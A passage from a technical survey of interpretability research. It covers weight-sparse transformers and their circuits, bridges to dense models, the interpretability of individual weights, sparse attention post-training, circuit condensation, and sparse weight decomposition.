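where c sets the price of keeping a node. A switch that jumps from off to on has no useful gradient, so the search substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. Afterwards, it looks for the number of nodes that just reaches a chosen task loss. The results depend heavily on settings such as c, and each combination of model and task took 256 pruning runs to tune.

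The search replaces each removed node's activation with its average over the whole training text (mean ablation). This is stricter than the method of Wang and colleagues, who averaged over sentences of the same form. An average over all kinds of code carries very little information about the task, so the circuit has to supply that information.

Gao and colleagues preferred this to interchange ablation, which misses whatever the paired prompts have in common. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so interchange ablation would miss the nodes that carry the name, even though the model needs them to find the right variable.

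Mean ablation is still a weaker test than replacing each removed node with its value on random training passages. In early experiments, the circuits did much worse on the stronger test.

### The comparison with a dense model

The main comparison used a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. Both were pruned by the same method to the same loss on the same tasks. Circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller on average.

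Comparing circuit sizes fairly requires models with the same pretraining loss, since a weaker model might have smaller circuits simply because it does less. The circuits must also reach the same task loss, since a circuit can be smaller if it does the task badly.

However, measuring a circuit's size by its connections, meaning the nonzero weights between the nodes that remain, gives sparse models an advantage. If 100 nodes feed into another 100, a dense model has 10,000 connections between them. A model with 1% as many nonzero weights, scattered at random, would have about 100. The sparse circuit could therefore have far fewer connections without having fewer nodes.

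An independent replication, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), measured circuit size in nodes instead of connections. Drori trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories and tested them on three tasks. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, choosing the right pronoun for a name and a simplified version of the indirect object task. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller. The advantage is therefore not just a result of counting connections, but its size depends on the task. Drori also found evidence that circuits pruned in this way can be unfaithful.

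### A circuit that closes strings

In Python, a string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. OpenAI describes a circuit that handles this in four steps.

1. When the model reads a quotation mark, one residual channel records single marks and another records double marks.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP turn these signals into a detector, which responds to either mark, and a classifier, which distinguishes the two types.
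3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and ignore the text in between. It copies the classifier's value to the end of the string.
4. The output layer converts that value into a higher score for the matching mark.

The circuit uses five residual channels, two MLP neurons, one channel for comparing positions and one for carrying the copied value. It still does the task when the rest of the model is ablated, and removing the circuit's few connections makes the full model fail.

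This description simplifies the attention head slightly by treating its query, the signal sent from the attending position, as constant. To test the simplification, Gao and colleagues fixed the query at one value and measured the loss on general training text. The loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so a constant query accounts for about 82% of the query's effect on the loss.

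One of the circuit's channels also has a clear meaning outside the task. Across ordinary code, its value is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose it as a good example and acknowledge that not all nodes have such a clear meaning.

### A circuit that counts brackets, and how to fool it

In the bracket-counting task, the model must decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. The model's method takes less computation than tracking each bracket as it opens and closes, as a programmer would.

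The model first marks the opening brackets. A head in an early layer then averages these marks over all the text so far and writes the result to residual channel 1249, which acts as a measure of nesting depth. Two layers later, another attention block applies a threshold to this value, and the model predicts two closing brackets if the value is high enough.

The attention block between these two does nearly the same thing as the first block and strengthens the depth signal. Gao and colleagues tested whether it added anything new by replacing its output on channel 1249 with a simple linear function of the first block's output. Loss on general text rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set the output to zero. They concluded that the block was redundant, left it out and scaled up the first block's signal to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, so they used it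 only after checks like this one.

An average depends on the length of a list as well as its number of opening brackets. A flat list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens has an average of 0.05, and a nested list of the same length with two has an average of 0.1. If the nested list grows to 60 tokens without any more brackets, its average falls to 0.033, lower than that of the flat list. A model that uses this circuit should therefore close long nested lists with too few brackets.

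Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the full, unpruned model. Making a nested list very long caused the model to predict a single closing bracket, and the errors tracked the value of channel 1249. They also produced the opposite error by putting brackets in a code comment before a flat list. This raised the average, and the model closed the list with two brackets.

Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on diluted lists. This is better evidence than the circuit's size, because the researchers predicted the failure from the circuit and then saw it in models they hadn't used to find the circuit. The shared mistake doesn't prove that the dense models have the same circuit, since other methods that rely on averages would also fail on long lists.

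The account of the bracket circuit is incomplete. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The account leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues could only partly explain how the model does the task about sets and strings. In their explanation, one head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

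### How much work a circuit takes

Leo Gao estimates in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that a person can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day. That day of work follows the automated search, which often leaves unnecessary nodes for someone to remove by hand.

The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small contains 26 whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. Gao considers the Python tasks roughly as complex, but their circuits in the sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits that the comparison somewhat favours the sparse models, because Wang and colleagues had to explain a model that already existed.

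The day's work also covers only a task chosen in advance. Neurons and connections picked at random from the model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Gao and colleagues doubted that they could have traced even the bracket circuit without prompts designed for the task. A researcher with one clear target behaviour can use the method now, but it doesn't yet explain a whole model.

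### The price in capability and computing power

Gao and colleagues trained models of various sizes and levels of sparsity, and plotted each model's pretraining loss against the average size of its circuits. For a fixed total number of weights, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. A setting that controls a model's complexity should produce this trade-off, which leaves no obvious point at which to stop increasing sparsity.

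Making the whole model larger improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size. If the number of nonzero weights stays the same while the total grows, training can spread them over more neurons and select from more possible connections. Larger models could therefore have a lower loss, smaller circuits, or some of both.

Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Even in the models they studied, concepts in the more complex tasks were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less so than in dense models. They suggest that much wider models might fix this, or that a small amount of superposition may be useful to a network.

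Circuit size is only one measure of interpretability. In another test, Gao and colleagues replaced every node in a circuit with a switch that could take just two values. If the circuit still works, a researcher has to explain only when each node is on, not how strongly it responds. For models of a given total size, allowing more nonzero weights usually made this replacement work better, although it also made circuits larger. Longer training lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

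The greatest practical obstacle is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. On an H100 chip, the units built for block multiplication can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can perform about 60 trillion. Training takes further computation because the procedure has to calculate updates for all the zero weights, any of which might become useful again.

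Better software could reduce the penalty. In his tests, Drori's code trains about three times as fast as OpenAI's released version. But Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised chips couldn't make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones, because the wiring needed to deliver each weight separately takes up space. They don't expect anyone to train the most capable models this way. Their long-term goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. Gao's essay mentions GPT-1 as a nearer target.

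### Bridges to an existing dense model

A researcher who wants to explain a particular dense model needs to link it to the sparse one. Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model together with bridges, pairs of maps that translate between the two models' residual streams at each layer. One map converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other does the reverse.

Besides predicting text, the sparse model and its bridges have to meet three requirements:

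- the translated activations should match those that the other model actually has at that layer;
- if the dense model processes the text up to some layer and the sparse model takes over from the translated activations, the final prediction should match the dense model's;
- the prediction should also match when the sparse model goes first and the dense model finishes.

The last two requirements push the sparse model to do a similar part of the work at each layer. Without them, it could reach the same answers by doing the work in a different order. Ideally, the models would be interchangeable at every layer in any combination, but with L layers there are 2^L combinations. Gao and colleagues trained only on those with a single switch from one model to the other.

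They tested bridges between a four-layer dense model and four-layer sparse models on two tasks. For the quotation task, they found a channel in the sparse model that distinguished single from double quotation marks. They gave both models a double-quoted string and calculated how the channel's value would change if the string were single-quoted. The bridge converted this into a change in the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark.

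The other task depends on how a line of code begins, since "while True" is followed by a colon but "return True" by a new line. Gao and colleagues chose a channel that was strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except". Moving it towards its value for "while True" made the dense model more likely to add a colon after "return True", though the effect was weaker than for quotation marks.

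In both cases, an interpretable channel in the sparse model led to a useful direction in the dense one. But the researchers tested only two channels, both chosen by hand. Also, changing the dense model's answer by pushing its activations in some direction doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to find the answer. A stronger test would trace a sparse circuit across the bridges, one layer at a time, and check that each step has a counterpart in the dense model.

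Some indirect evidence suggests that sparse and dense models behave alike. Gao and colleagues found that the tokens sparse models struggled to predict were usually hard for dense models too. The correlation was about as strong as that between dense models trained from different random starting weights. However, models with different circuits could still make similar errors, because some tokens are hard for any model.

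Bridges might reduce the compute needed if they had to cover only a narrow range of text. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to match a dense one only on cases of, for example, deception or refusal, without reproducing the dense model's other abilities. Other methods retrain the existing model to use fewer connections, so they don't need a second model.

### Explaining single weights

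The circuits explain what some weights do for one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has an explanation that holds across all kinds of text. They tested MLP weights from two sparse models and two dense ones.

The researchers set each weight to zero in turn and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. They gave the most affected passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions intended to describe them. A function might return true when the current token is "import" or "from".

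To test a function, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the function returned true. If the function describes the weight correctly, this should undo most of the rise in loss, while restoring the weight only where the function returned false should undo very little. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it where the function returns true reduces the rise to 0.00004, and restoring it only where the function returns false leaves a rise of 0.00036, then the function accounts for 90% of the effect and its opposite for 10%.

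A weight counted as interpretable if its best function accounted for at least 75% of the effect and the function's opposite for at most 25%. The function also had to return true in no more than half of all positions, because a function that always returned true would otherwise pass without describing anything.

Testing on new text was essential. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the functions, on one new sample, and reliably across ten new samples.

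| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These figures match the column for one new sample. The stricter test lowered every figure, most of all for the dense models. Many of the dense models' apparent successes had depended on which text the researchers happened to use.

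Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the share of interpretable weights from 1.5% to 9.6%. The figure for Gao and colleagues' model may be higher partly because the model predicts Python code and many of the successful functions simply detect particular tokens.

Weights with a large effect on the loss were easier to explain. In the sparse models, about a quarter of them passed the strict test. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates.

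One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights matter mainly for one-digit numbers, others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. Describing the whole neuron as a number detector would leave out this difference between its weights.

In the circuit that closes strings, one weight lowers the chance of a closing quotation mark while the string is still open. Functions that used only the current token failed completely on this weight, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. When the functions could also use up to eight earlier tokens, the best one passed easily. Other weights may have failed because their role depends on meaning or on distant text, which these functions can't express.

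Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the strict test. A successful description also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does, so a researcher would still need the circuit to explain how the weights work together.

### Attempts to go further

Nobody has yet extended the method far beyond its original size. A November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues describes interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters as challenging, and says the training takes much more compute than usual. Later studies have mostly used the method as a tool in small models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models at five levels of sparsity, with three random starting points for each. Its detailed circuit comparisons use a model with 75% of its weights at zero, which has about 25 times as many nonzero weights as it would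 at 99% sparsity.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, kept the weights dense and limited the number of active neurons instead, which takes less compute than limiting the number of connections. Their main model has five layers and was trained on children's stories. In each MLP, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons can be active at any position.

They trained 35 models with different widths and limits, and found that the loss was approximately proportional to

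M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP and K the number of active neurons. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLP about 2.3 times as wide cancels this out. A language model's descriptions of single neurons predicted when they would be active with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

Korznikov and colleagues also found small circuits. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons recovered 95% of the probability the model gave to its answer, and the median was 12. But each circuit covers a single prompt and counts only MLP neurons, so these sizes aren't comparable with those of Gao and colleagues' circuits, which have to work for a whole task and include the attention channels.

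In a larger experiment, *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) limits where each part of an MLP can write. It divides the MLP into 768 small networks, called experts. Each expert reads the whole residual stream but writes to only one of its channels. Two experts in the same layer can't write over each other's output. The model uses 38 experts for each token.

Mankash and colleagues' model has 274 million parameters. Its loss was 2.417, slightly lower than the 2.452 of a dense model needing about the same computation per token. A standard mixture of experts, in which every expert can write to every channel, had the lowest loss, 2.22, but its channels were the hardest to interpret. On a score for how specifically a description fitted its own channel, Mankash and colleagues' model got 0.523, the dense model 0.375 and the standard mixture 0.268.

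These channels also affect the model's answers. After "A right angle is 90", the model predicted "degrees". Copying the values of seven channels from that prompt into "A rectangle has four" changed the prediction from "sides" to "degrees". This design avoids the hundredfold increase in compute that comes with scattered weights, but it separates concepts only where an MLP writes its output. Attention and later layers can mix them again.

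## Retraining an existing model to use fewer connections

Researchers can continue training an existing dense model while limiting the connections it uses, instead of training a sparse model from scratch. The limit can apply to the whole model or to one target behaviour. A general limit uses no information about the target, so it meets Vaintrob's condition for degrading a model. A targeted limit lets the researcher keep cutting connections until the chosen behaviour starts to fail. Both change the weights, so the resulting circuit may differ from the one in the original model.

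### Limiting attention across the whole model

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) limit how often attention heads move information between positions. An attention edge is a link within one head from one position to an earlier one. An ordinary head gives every earlier position a weight above zero, so information flows along every edge, even if most carry very little. A simple penalty on the weights would shrink them without removing any edges.

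Draye and colleagues therefore add a gate to each edge, which is either open (1) or closed (0). The gate between positions *i* and *j* opens with probability

σ(q_i · k_j)

where q_i is the query from the position that receives information, k_j is the key of the position it might read from, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. A closed gate multiplies the edge's attention weight by zero. The head already computes these queries and keys, so the original weights fit the new design without any changes.

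Training then looks for the fewest open gates at which the loss stays within a limit, τ. It adjusts the model's weights to lower the following quantity, and a multiplier λ to raise it:

(expected number of open gates) + λ · (loss − τ)

While the loss is below the limit, λ falls and training prioritizes closing gates. If the loss exceeds the limit, λ rises and training prioritizes restoring the predictions. The researcher chooses an acceptable loss instead of guessing in advance how sparse the attention can be.

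Draye and colleagues set the loss limit at 3.50 for GPT-2 small, which had an original loss of 3.48, and at 2.29 for OLMo-7B, which had an original loss of 2.25. Both models finished within 0.01 of their limits. On average, GPT-2 then used 0.22% of its attention edges and OLMo used 0.44%. For GPT-2, that is fewer than ten edges per head in a passage of 64 tokens. Training on a single H100 chip took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo.

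Those models worked with short passages of 64 and 512 tokens. In a preliminary test with passages of up to 8,192 tokens, a one-billion-parameter Llama model kept about 0.4% of its attention edges. It found a fact hidden in a long text 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a dense version with the same further training.

This use of a complexity dial differs from the general recipe in *Dmitry's koan* because the loss hardly rises. Memorised cases and other confounders that lower the loss probably remain. The constraint changes how widely the model spreads each mechanism, but not which mechanisms it has. It also leaves the MLPs dense, so concepts can still share neurons.

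### Smaller circuits that are partly new

Draye and colleagues trained small models to add two-digit numbers, with and without the sparsity penalty. The ordinary model spread information about each digit over all the positions. In the sparse model, each digit of the answer attended to the matching digits of the two numbers, and the next layer looked up the carry only when there was one.

To compare circuits in the language models, the researchers replaced the activation of each head and attention edge, then ranked these components by how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. They then counted how many of the top-ranked components were needed to preserve 90% of that preference. They tested GPT-2 on identifying indirect objects and choosing a later year, and OLMo on a longer version of the indirect object task and completing Python documentation. The sparse models needed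 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, the number of heads fell from 61 to 9, and the remaining heads showed a clean induction pattern.

The penalty partly explains the fall in edges, since a model with 0.2% of its attention edges has few left to count. Training did not penalise the number of heads, so the smaller reduction in heads is better evidence of simpler circuits. The figures also depend on the method. Draye and colleagues ranked components separately for each prompt and used zero or mean ablation, whichever gave the smaller circuit. Ranking components once for a whole task gave broadly similar results.

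Sparse attention also makes it easier to see how one concept influences another. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, networks that stand in for a model's MLPs and represent their computation as sparsely active features. They traced how features for "large" raised the score of "small" in response to the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". Five heads carried 80% of that influence in the sparse GPT-2, compared with more than forty in the original. Computing a full map of such influences took minutes instead of hours.

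The sparse model's circuits only partly match the old ones. On two tasks, only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after retraining. Individual attention edges overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues say they are not trying to preserve the dense model's circuit and expect training to reorganise the computation. A researcher who wants to know how the original GPT-2 does a task can use the sparse circuit as a hypothesis, but would have to test it in the original.

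### Condensing one behaviour

*Circuit Condensation* (August 2026) removes connections for a single target behaviour, chosen in advance. It treats each attention head and each MLP as a component. GPT-2 small then has 2,041 connections, fewer than in the ACDC experiments because all the heads in a layer share a single input. The largest model tested, Qwen3-4B, has 43,993.

The procedure removes connections by interchange ablation and repeats four steps.

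1. **Rank.** Estimate the importance of every remaining connection with EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the altered activations and the normal ones. A single gradient can miss an important connection if the metric happens to be flat at that point.
2. **Cut.** Remove the 30% of connections with the lowest scores.
3. **Heal.** Train a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model's frozen ones, so that the remaining connections reproduce the original model's outputs.
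4. **Accept or restore.** Keep the cut if the model passes two checks on separate data. Otherwise, go back to the last accepted state and try a cut half as large, down to a minimum of 5%.

Smaller cuts help near the end because accuracy typically stays level for many rounds and then collapses. The procedure reranks the connections after every accepted cut, since a connection may become more important once others are removed.

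The accuracy and capability checks each have a tolerance of 0.05. Task accuracy may fall by at most 0.05, so if the full model scores 0.99, both the circuit and the adapted model with every connection open must score at least 0.94. The capability check limits the damage to other abilities. With every connection open, the adapted model's perplexity on a fixed set of 320 prompts, including code, mathematics and general prose, may be at most 1.05 times the original model's, which allows the loss to rise by about 0.05.

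Healing trains the adapter to match the original model's whole distribution of next-token probabilities, rather than to give the correct answer. Suppose the original gives the right verb a probability of 60% and the wrong one 30%. Training on the right answer would reward the adapter for raising 60% to 100% through any of the remaining connections, even if the original didn't use them that way. It would also train the adapter to correct the original's mistakes. Matching the distribution penalises both changes, but it constrains only the outputs, so the adapter could still learn to produce the same probabilities in a different way.

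### How much smaller the circuits are

*Circuit Condensation* tested four behaviours in eight models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with three random seeds for each combination. The behaviours were identifying the indirect object, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject despite a distracting noun between them, repeating a pattern (induction), and completing Python documentation. The comparison method ranked the original model's connections with EAP-IG and kept the smallest circuit within the same accuracy tolerance.

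Condensed circuits were smaller than frozen ones in 30 of the 32 combinations of behaviour and model. The geometric mean of the reductions was 8.1 times, and the largest reduction was 316 times. A few extreme cases raise the arithmetic mean to 29.6 times. In GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit for indirect objects has 58 connections, compared with 256 for a frozen circuit of the same accuracy.

The table gives the average reduction for each behaviour. It also shows how the adapted model's accuracy changed when the experimenter removed either the condensed circuit or the same number of randomly chosen connections.

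| Behaviour | Times smaller than frozen circuit | Accuracy, all connections | Accuracy, circuit removed | Accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 17.7 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Verb agreement | 5.1 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Induction | 18.2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Documentation | 2.7 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

In the two exceptions, condensation kept more connections than the frozen search: 1,877 versus 798 for documentation in Qwen3-0.6B, and 453 versus 240 for verb agreement in GPT-2 small. On documentation, the capability check often stopped the cutting while task accuracy was still perfect. The sizes of those circuits reflect how much the procedure could cut without harming other abilities, and smaller circuits might still have done the task.

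The capability check also constrained the Gemma models less than the other families. It rarely rejected a cut in them because healing happened to improve their perplexity on the 320 prompts. Without Gemma, the average reduction falls to 5.8-fold.

### What the retraining contributes

To test whether repeated ranking and cutting finds smaller circuits even without retraining, *Circuit Condensation* ran the same loop with the weights frozen. The resulting circuits were larger than the condensed ones in 29 of 32 combinations, and 7.4 times as large on average. That is nearly the whole 8.1-fold advantage, so repeated ranking and cutting contributes little by itself.

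Retraining without cutting connections doesn't work either. When the adapter trained with every connection open, the importance scores stayed as widely spread as before. Ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers concentrated the behaviour somewhat, and a frozen search then found circuits about half the usual size. These were still 4.7 times larger than the condensed circuits, and the models' perplexity on the 320 prompts had risen by 37%.

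Gradual cutting matters most for the smallest circuits. Among those with 16 connections or fewer, condensed circuits had a median accuracy of 0.965. Removing the same number of connections in five stages gave 0.450, and removing them all at once gave 0.026, even though each cut was followed by up to four times as much healing as a normal round. For circuits with more than 200 connections, five stages worked about as well as the full procedure.

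The loop doesn't always find the smallest circuit. An alternative method trained the adapter and an on-off switch for each connection at the same time. It produced no acceptable circuit in 20 of the 32 combinations, but it found a smaller circuit than condensation in five. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, it kept 5 connections where condensation kept 58. The search over its settings was limited, so more tuning might improve its results.

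The effect was specific to the chosen behaviour rather than a general simplification of the model. After condensation for indirect objects, a frozen search on the adapted model found a circuit for that task 16 times smaller than in the original, while circuits for the other three behaviours stayed the same size. Researchers therefore have to repeat the procedure for every new target. The median run took about three hours on one A100 chip, and the largest model took up to 17.5 hours.

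### Testing every subset

Some tests are possible only on a small circuit. Proving that every connection in a circuit is needed requires checking that no smaller subset of them would be enough. A circuit with 13 connections has 2^13 = 8,192 subsets, counting the empty one and the full circuit, and a computer can test them all. A circuit with 400 connections has 2^400 subsets, which is too many to test. Testing how connections depend on each other requires removing them in pairs, and there are 78 pairs in a circuit with 13 connections and 79,800 in one with 400.

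Nineteen of the condensed circuits had 13 connections or fewer, and *Circuit Condensation* tested every subset of each. Eleven were exactly minimal, meaning that no smaller subset met the accuracy tolerance. Seven had one to three unnecessary connections, and the last had 12 connections when 3 were enough. The 19 frozen circuits matched to them for accuracy were all too large to test this way; the smallest had 68 connections.

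The circuit is "exactly minimal" only compared with its own subsets, with the adapter fixed. A different circuit, or the same model with a different adapter, might do the task with fewer connections.

Removing connections one at a time would have given a misleading picture of the larger circuits. In circuits with at most eight connections, typically every connection mattered by itself. Removing a whole circuit destroyed the behaviour, but across circuits of all sizes, only 2.5–15% of connections, depending on the task, lowered accuracy by 0.05 or more when removed alone.

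The pair tests help explain this. Every circuit tested had at least one pair of connections whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects, and a typical connection interacted with about seven others. In most of the strong interactions, removing both connections did less damage than their separate effects would suggest, as we would expect if removing one had already disabled most of what the other contributed to.

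### Whether the circuit still describes the original model

A condensed circuit is a circuit in the adapted model. The adapter increases the parameter count by only 0.9–1.9%, but it can change what every remaining head and MLP does. With all connections closed, accuracy falls to chance or below, so the adapter can't do the task alone. But this doesn't show that the remaining components do the task the way they did in the original model.

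The connections in the condensed circuit were already important in the original model. A frozen circuit typically contained all of them, compared with 8% expected by chance. Condensation therefore seems to concentrate a behaviour in existing connections, though the information they carry can change.

The indirect object task allows a closer comparison, because Wang and colleagues had already assigned roles to 26 of GPT-2 small's heads. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, including 17 of those 26. The frozen circuit of equal accuracy has 61 heads, including 25 of the 26. A random choice of 24 of the model's 144 heads would include about four of the documented ones, so the condensed circuit overlaps with the known mechanism far more than expected by chance.

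It also leaves out nine documented heads, including three of the eight backup name movers and the heads that record the previous token. A ranking made while the main name movers are working gives the backups low scores. *Circuit Condensation* therefore describes the result as sufficient for the task but not a reconstruction of the published circuit. The result would be a poor guide to what GPT-2 does when its main name movers fail.

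A more surprising result came from an intervention on the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Swapping in these heads' signal from a prompt that repeats the other name should change the answer accordingly. It did in 93.0% of cases for the condensed circuit, 73.5% for the frozen circuit and 64.5% for the unmodified model. The condensed circuit therefore follows the published algorithm more closely than the model the algorithm was meant to explain. The unmodified model probably has other routes to the answer that the swap doesn't affect. The condensed circuit's cleaner result is useful for understanding the algorithm, but it also shows that the circuit differs from the original model.

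On new prompts, the circuits' outputs stayed close to those of the original models. Their median agreement on the answer was 96.5%, and the median divergence between their predictions was 0.215. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the divergence was 0.056, compared with 0.50 for the frozen circuit. But healing trains the adapter to reduce this divergence, and the frozen circuit has no such training. The low divergence shows that healing works on new prompts from the same templates, but it gives little information about the mechanism.

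Predicting the original model's errors is a harder test. *Circuit Condensation* used the circuit's margin between the right answer and the wrong ones as a measure of confidence, and tested whether the original model tended to fail where that margin was low. The score is the probability that a random error has a lower margin than a random correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5. Condensed circuits had a median score of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for frozen circuits of the same size, and scored higher in 10 of 11 cases.

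All 11 cases involved verb agreement or induction, because the models made almost no mistakes on indirect objects and the documentation task didn't suit the measure. Frozen circuits at their full size reached 0.981, but they had up to 500 times as many connections, and in four cases the "circuit" was the entire model. The condensed circuits' advantage also comes partly from healing, which trains the adapter to copy the original's probabilities, including its mistakes. Two different mechanisms could pass this test if they did poorly on the same sentences.

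Other results limit what a condensed circuit can establish:

- The capability check missed some damage. On Wikipedia text that the procedure never used, perplexity rose by a median of 9% and by about 70% in the worst case.
- Some circuits depend on interchange ablation. Under mean ablation, the accuracy of certain documentation circuits fell to zero.
- The size can vary with the random seed. For indirect objects in Llama-3.2-3B, the three runs ended with between 8 and 267 connections, although smaller circuits mostly lay inside larger ones across the experiment as a whole.
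- The count treats an MLP as one component, so even a circuit with three connections may contain a lot of unexplained computation.

None of the checks compares the computation inside a retained component before and after healing. A researcher could do this by testing whether the unmodified model also performs a step identified in the condensed circuit.

The problem is smaller when fine-tuning created the target behaviour. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) trains a new behaviour through a sparse adapter and looks for the circuit inside that adapter. Removing the right circuit should then make the model act as if it had never learned the behaviour.

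### Rewriting weights without retraining

A third option is to keep what a weight matrix computes and express it with sparser parts. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

The method approximates a weight matrix W with the product of two matrices, A and B, chosen to reproduce W's outputs on a small sample of text with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that connects some of W's inputs to some of its outputs. Researchers can rank and ablate these units like any other component.

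The singular value decomposition used for low-rank truncation also splits a matrix into such units without any error, but each unit connects to nearly every input and output. Yan and colleagues found that, in GPT-2 small, circuits built from these dense units needed more connections to preserve the same behaviour than circuits built from sparse units.

Yan and colleagues also compared their method, sparse decomposition, with transcoders and with a method that learns to split weights into components. They matched the replacements so that the models' losses differed by at most 0.001. Sparse decomposition produced circuits with fewer connections while using less than 1% as much data. The same pattern held for a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model than any in the condensation experiments. As with weight-sparse models, counting connections favours a method that limits them by design,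 but Yan and colleagues report that their circuits also needed fewer units.

The method needs no retraining when it replaces a single matrix, but small errors add up when it replaces many at once. After Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the model's loss was 3.90. They then trained the nonzero entries without allowing any new ones, and the loss fell to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights had a loss of 3.45.

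The decomposed model used 20.6 million tokens for this and the sparse model used 2.9 billion, but the first figure excludes GPT-2's original training text. Both models were only about 68% sparse, much denser than the models for which Gao and colleagues published circuits. At greater sparsity, the decomposition would have to discard more of each matrix, and the result would depend more on retraining.

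Even a single matrix has many decompositions. The units depend on the sample of text, the starting point and the number of nonzero entries allowed. When Yan and colleagues fitted A and B to the weights without using any text, their product was closer to the original matrix, with a relative error of 0.366 instead of 0.415, but under heavy sparsity the model's loss was higher. Two researchers could therefore decompose the same matrix accurately and get different units, and a circuit that looks simple in one set of units might not in the other.

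## Studying a smaller model or a smaller change

Researchers can also leave the model intact and study something smaller instead, such as a tiny model that shows the same behaviour, the change that fine-tuning made to a model, or a series of models that differ in one training setting. As with weight-sparse models, the findings may not hold for the model of interest.

### Every direct weight in a one-layer model

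A one-layer transformer is about the smallest language model that has all the usual parts. Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic trained one on English text and code for *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). It has 2.9 million parameters, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 numbers.

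They tried to explain the model by its virtual weights, which give the direct effect of one understandable unit on another. For example, the virtual weight from the current token "IN" to the next token "E" is the dot product of the vector that "IN" adds to the residual stream and the vector that the output layer uses to score "E". If this weight is positive, "IN" directly raises the score of "E" wherever "IN" appears.

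The units are tokens, positions in the text, output scores and 4,096 features from a transcoder that stands in for the MLP. The virtual weights between them fall into six families:

- from tokens and positions straight to output scores;
- from tokens and positions to features;
- from features to output scores;
- from earlier tokens and positions, through an attention head, to output scores;
- from earlier tokens and positions, through an attention head, to features;
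- between pairs of tokens or positions, which set how strongly one attends to the other.

The model has about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times its number of parameters. These weights reproduce the model's predictions exactly when combined with a correction for the transcoder's errors. This works because the model lacks the normalisation steps that most transformers have, so each path is a fixed product of matrices.

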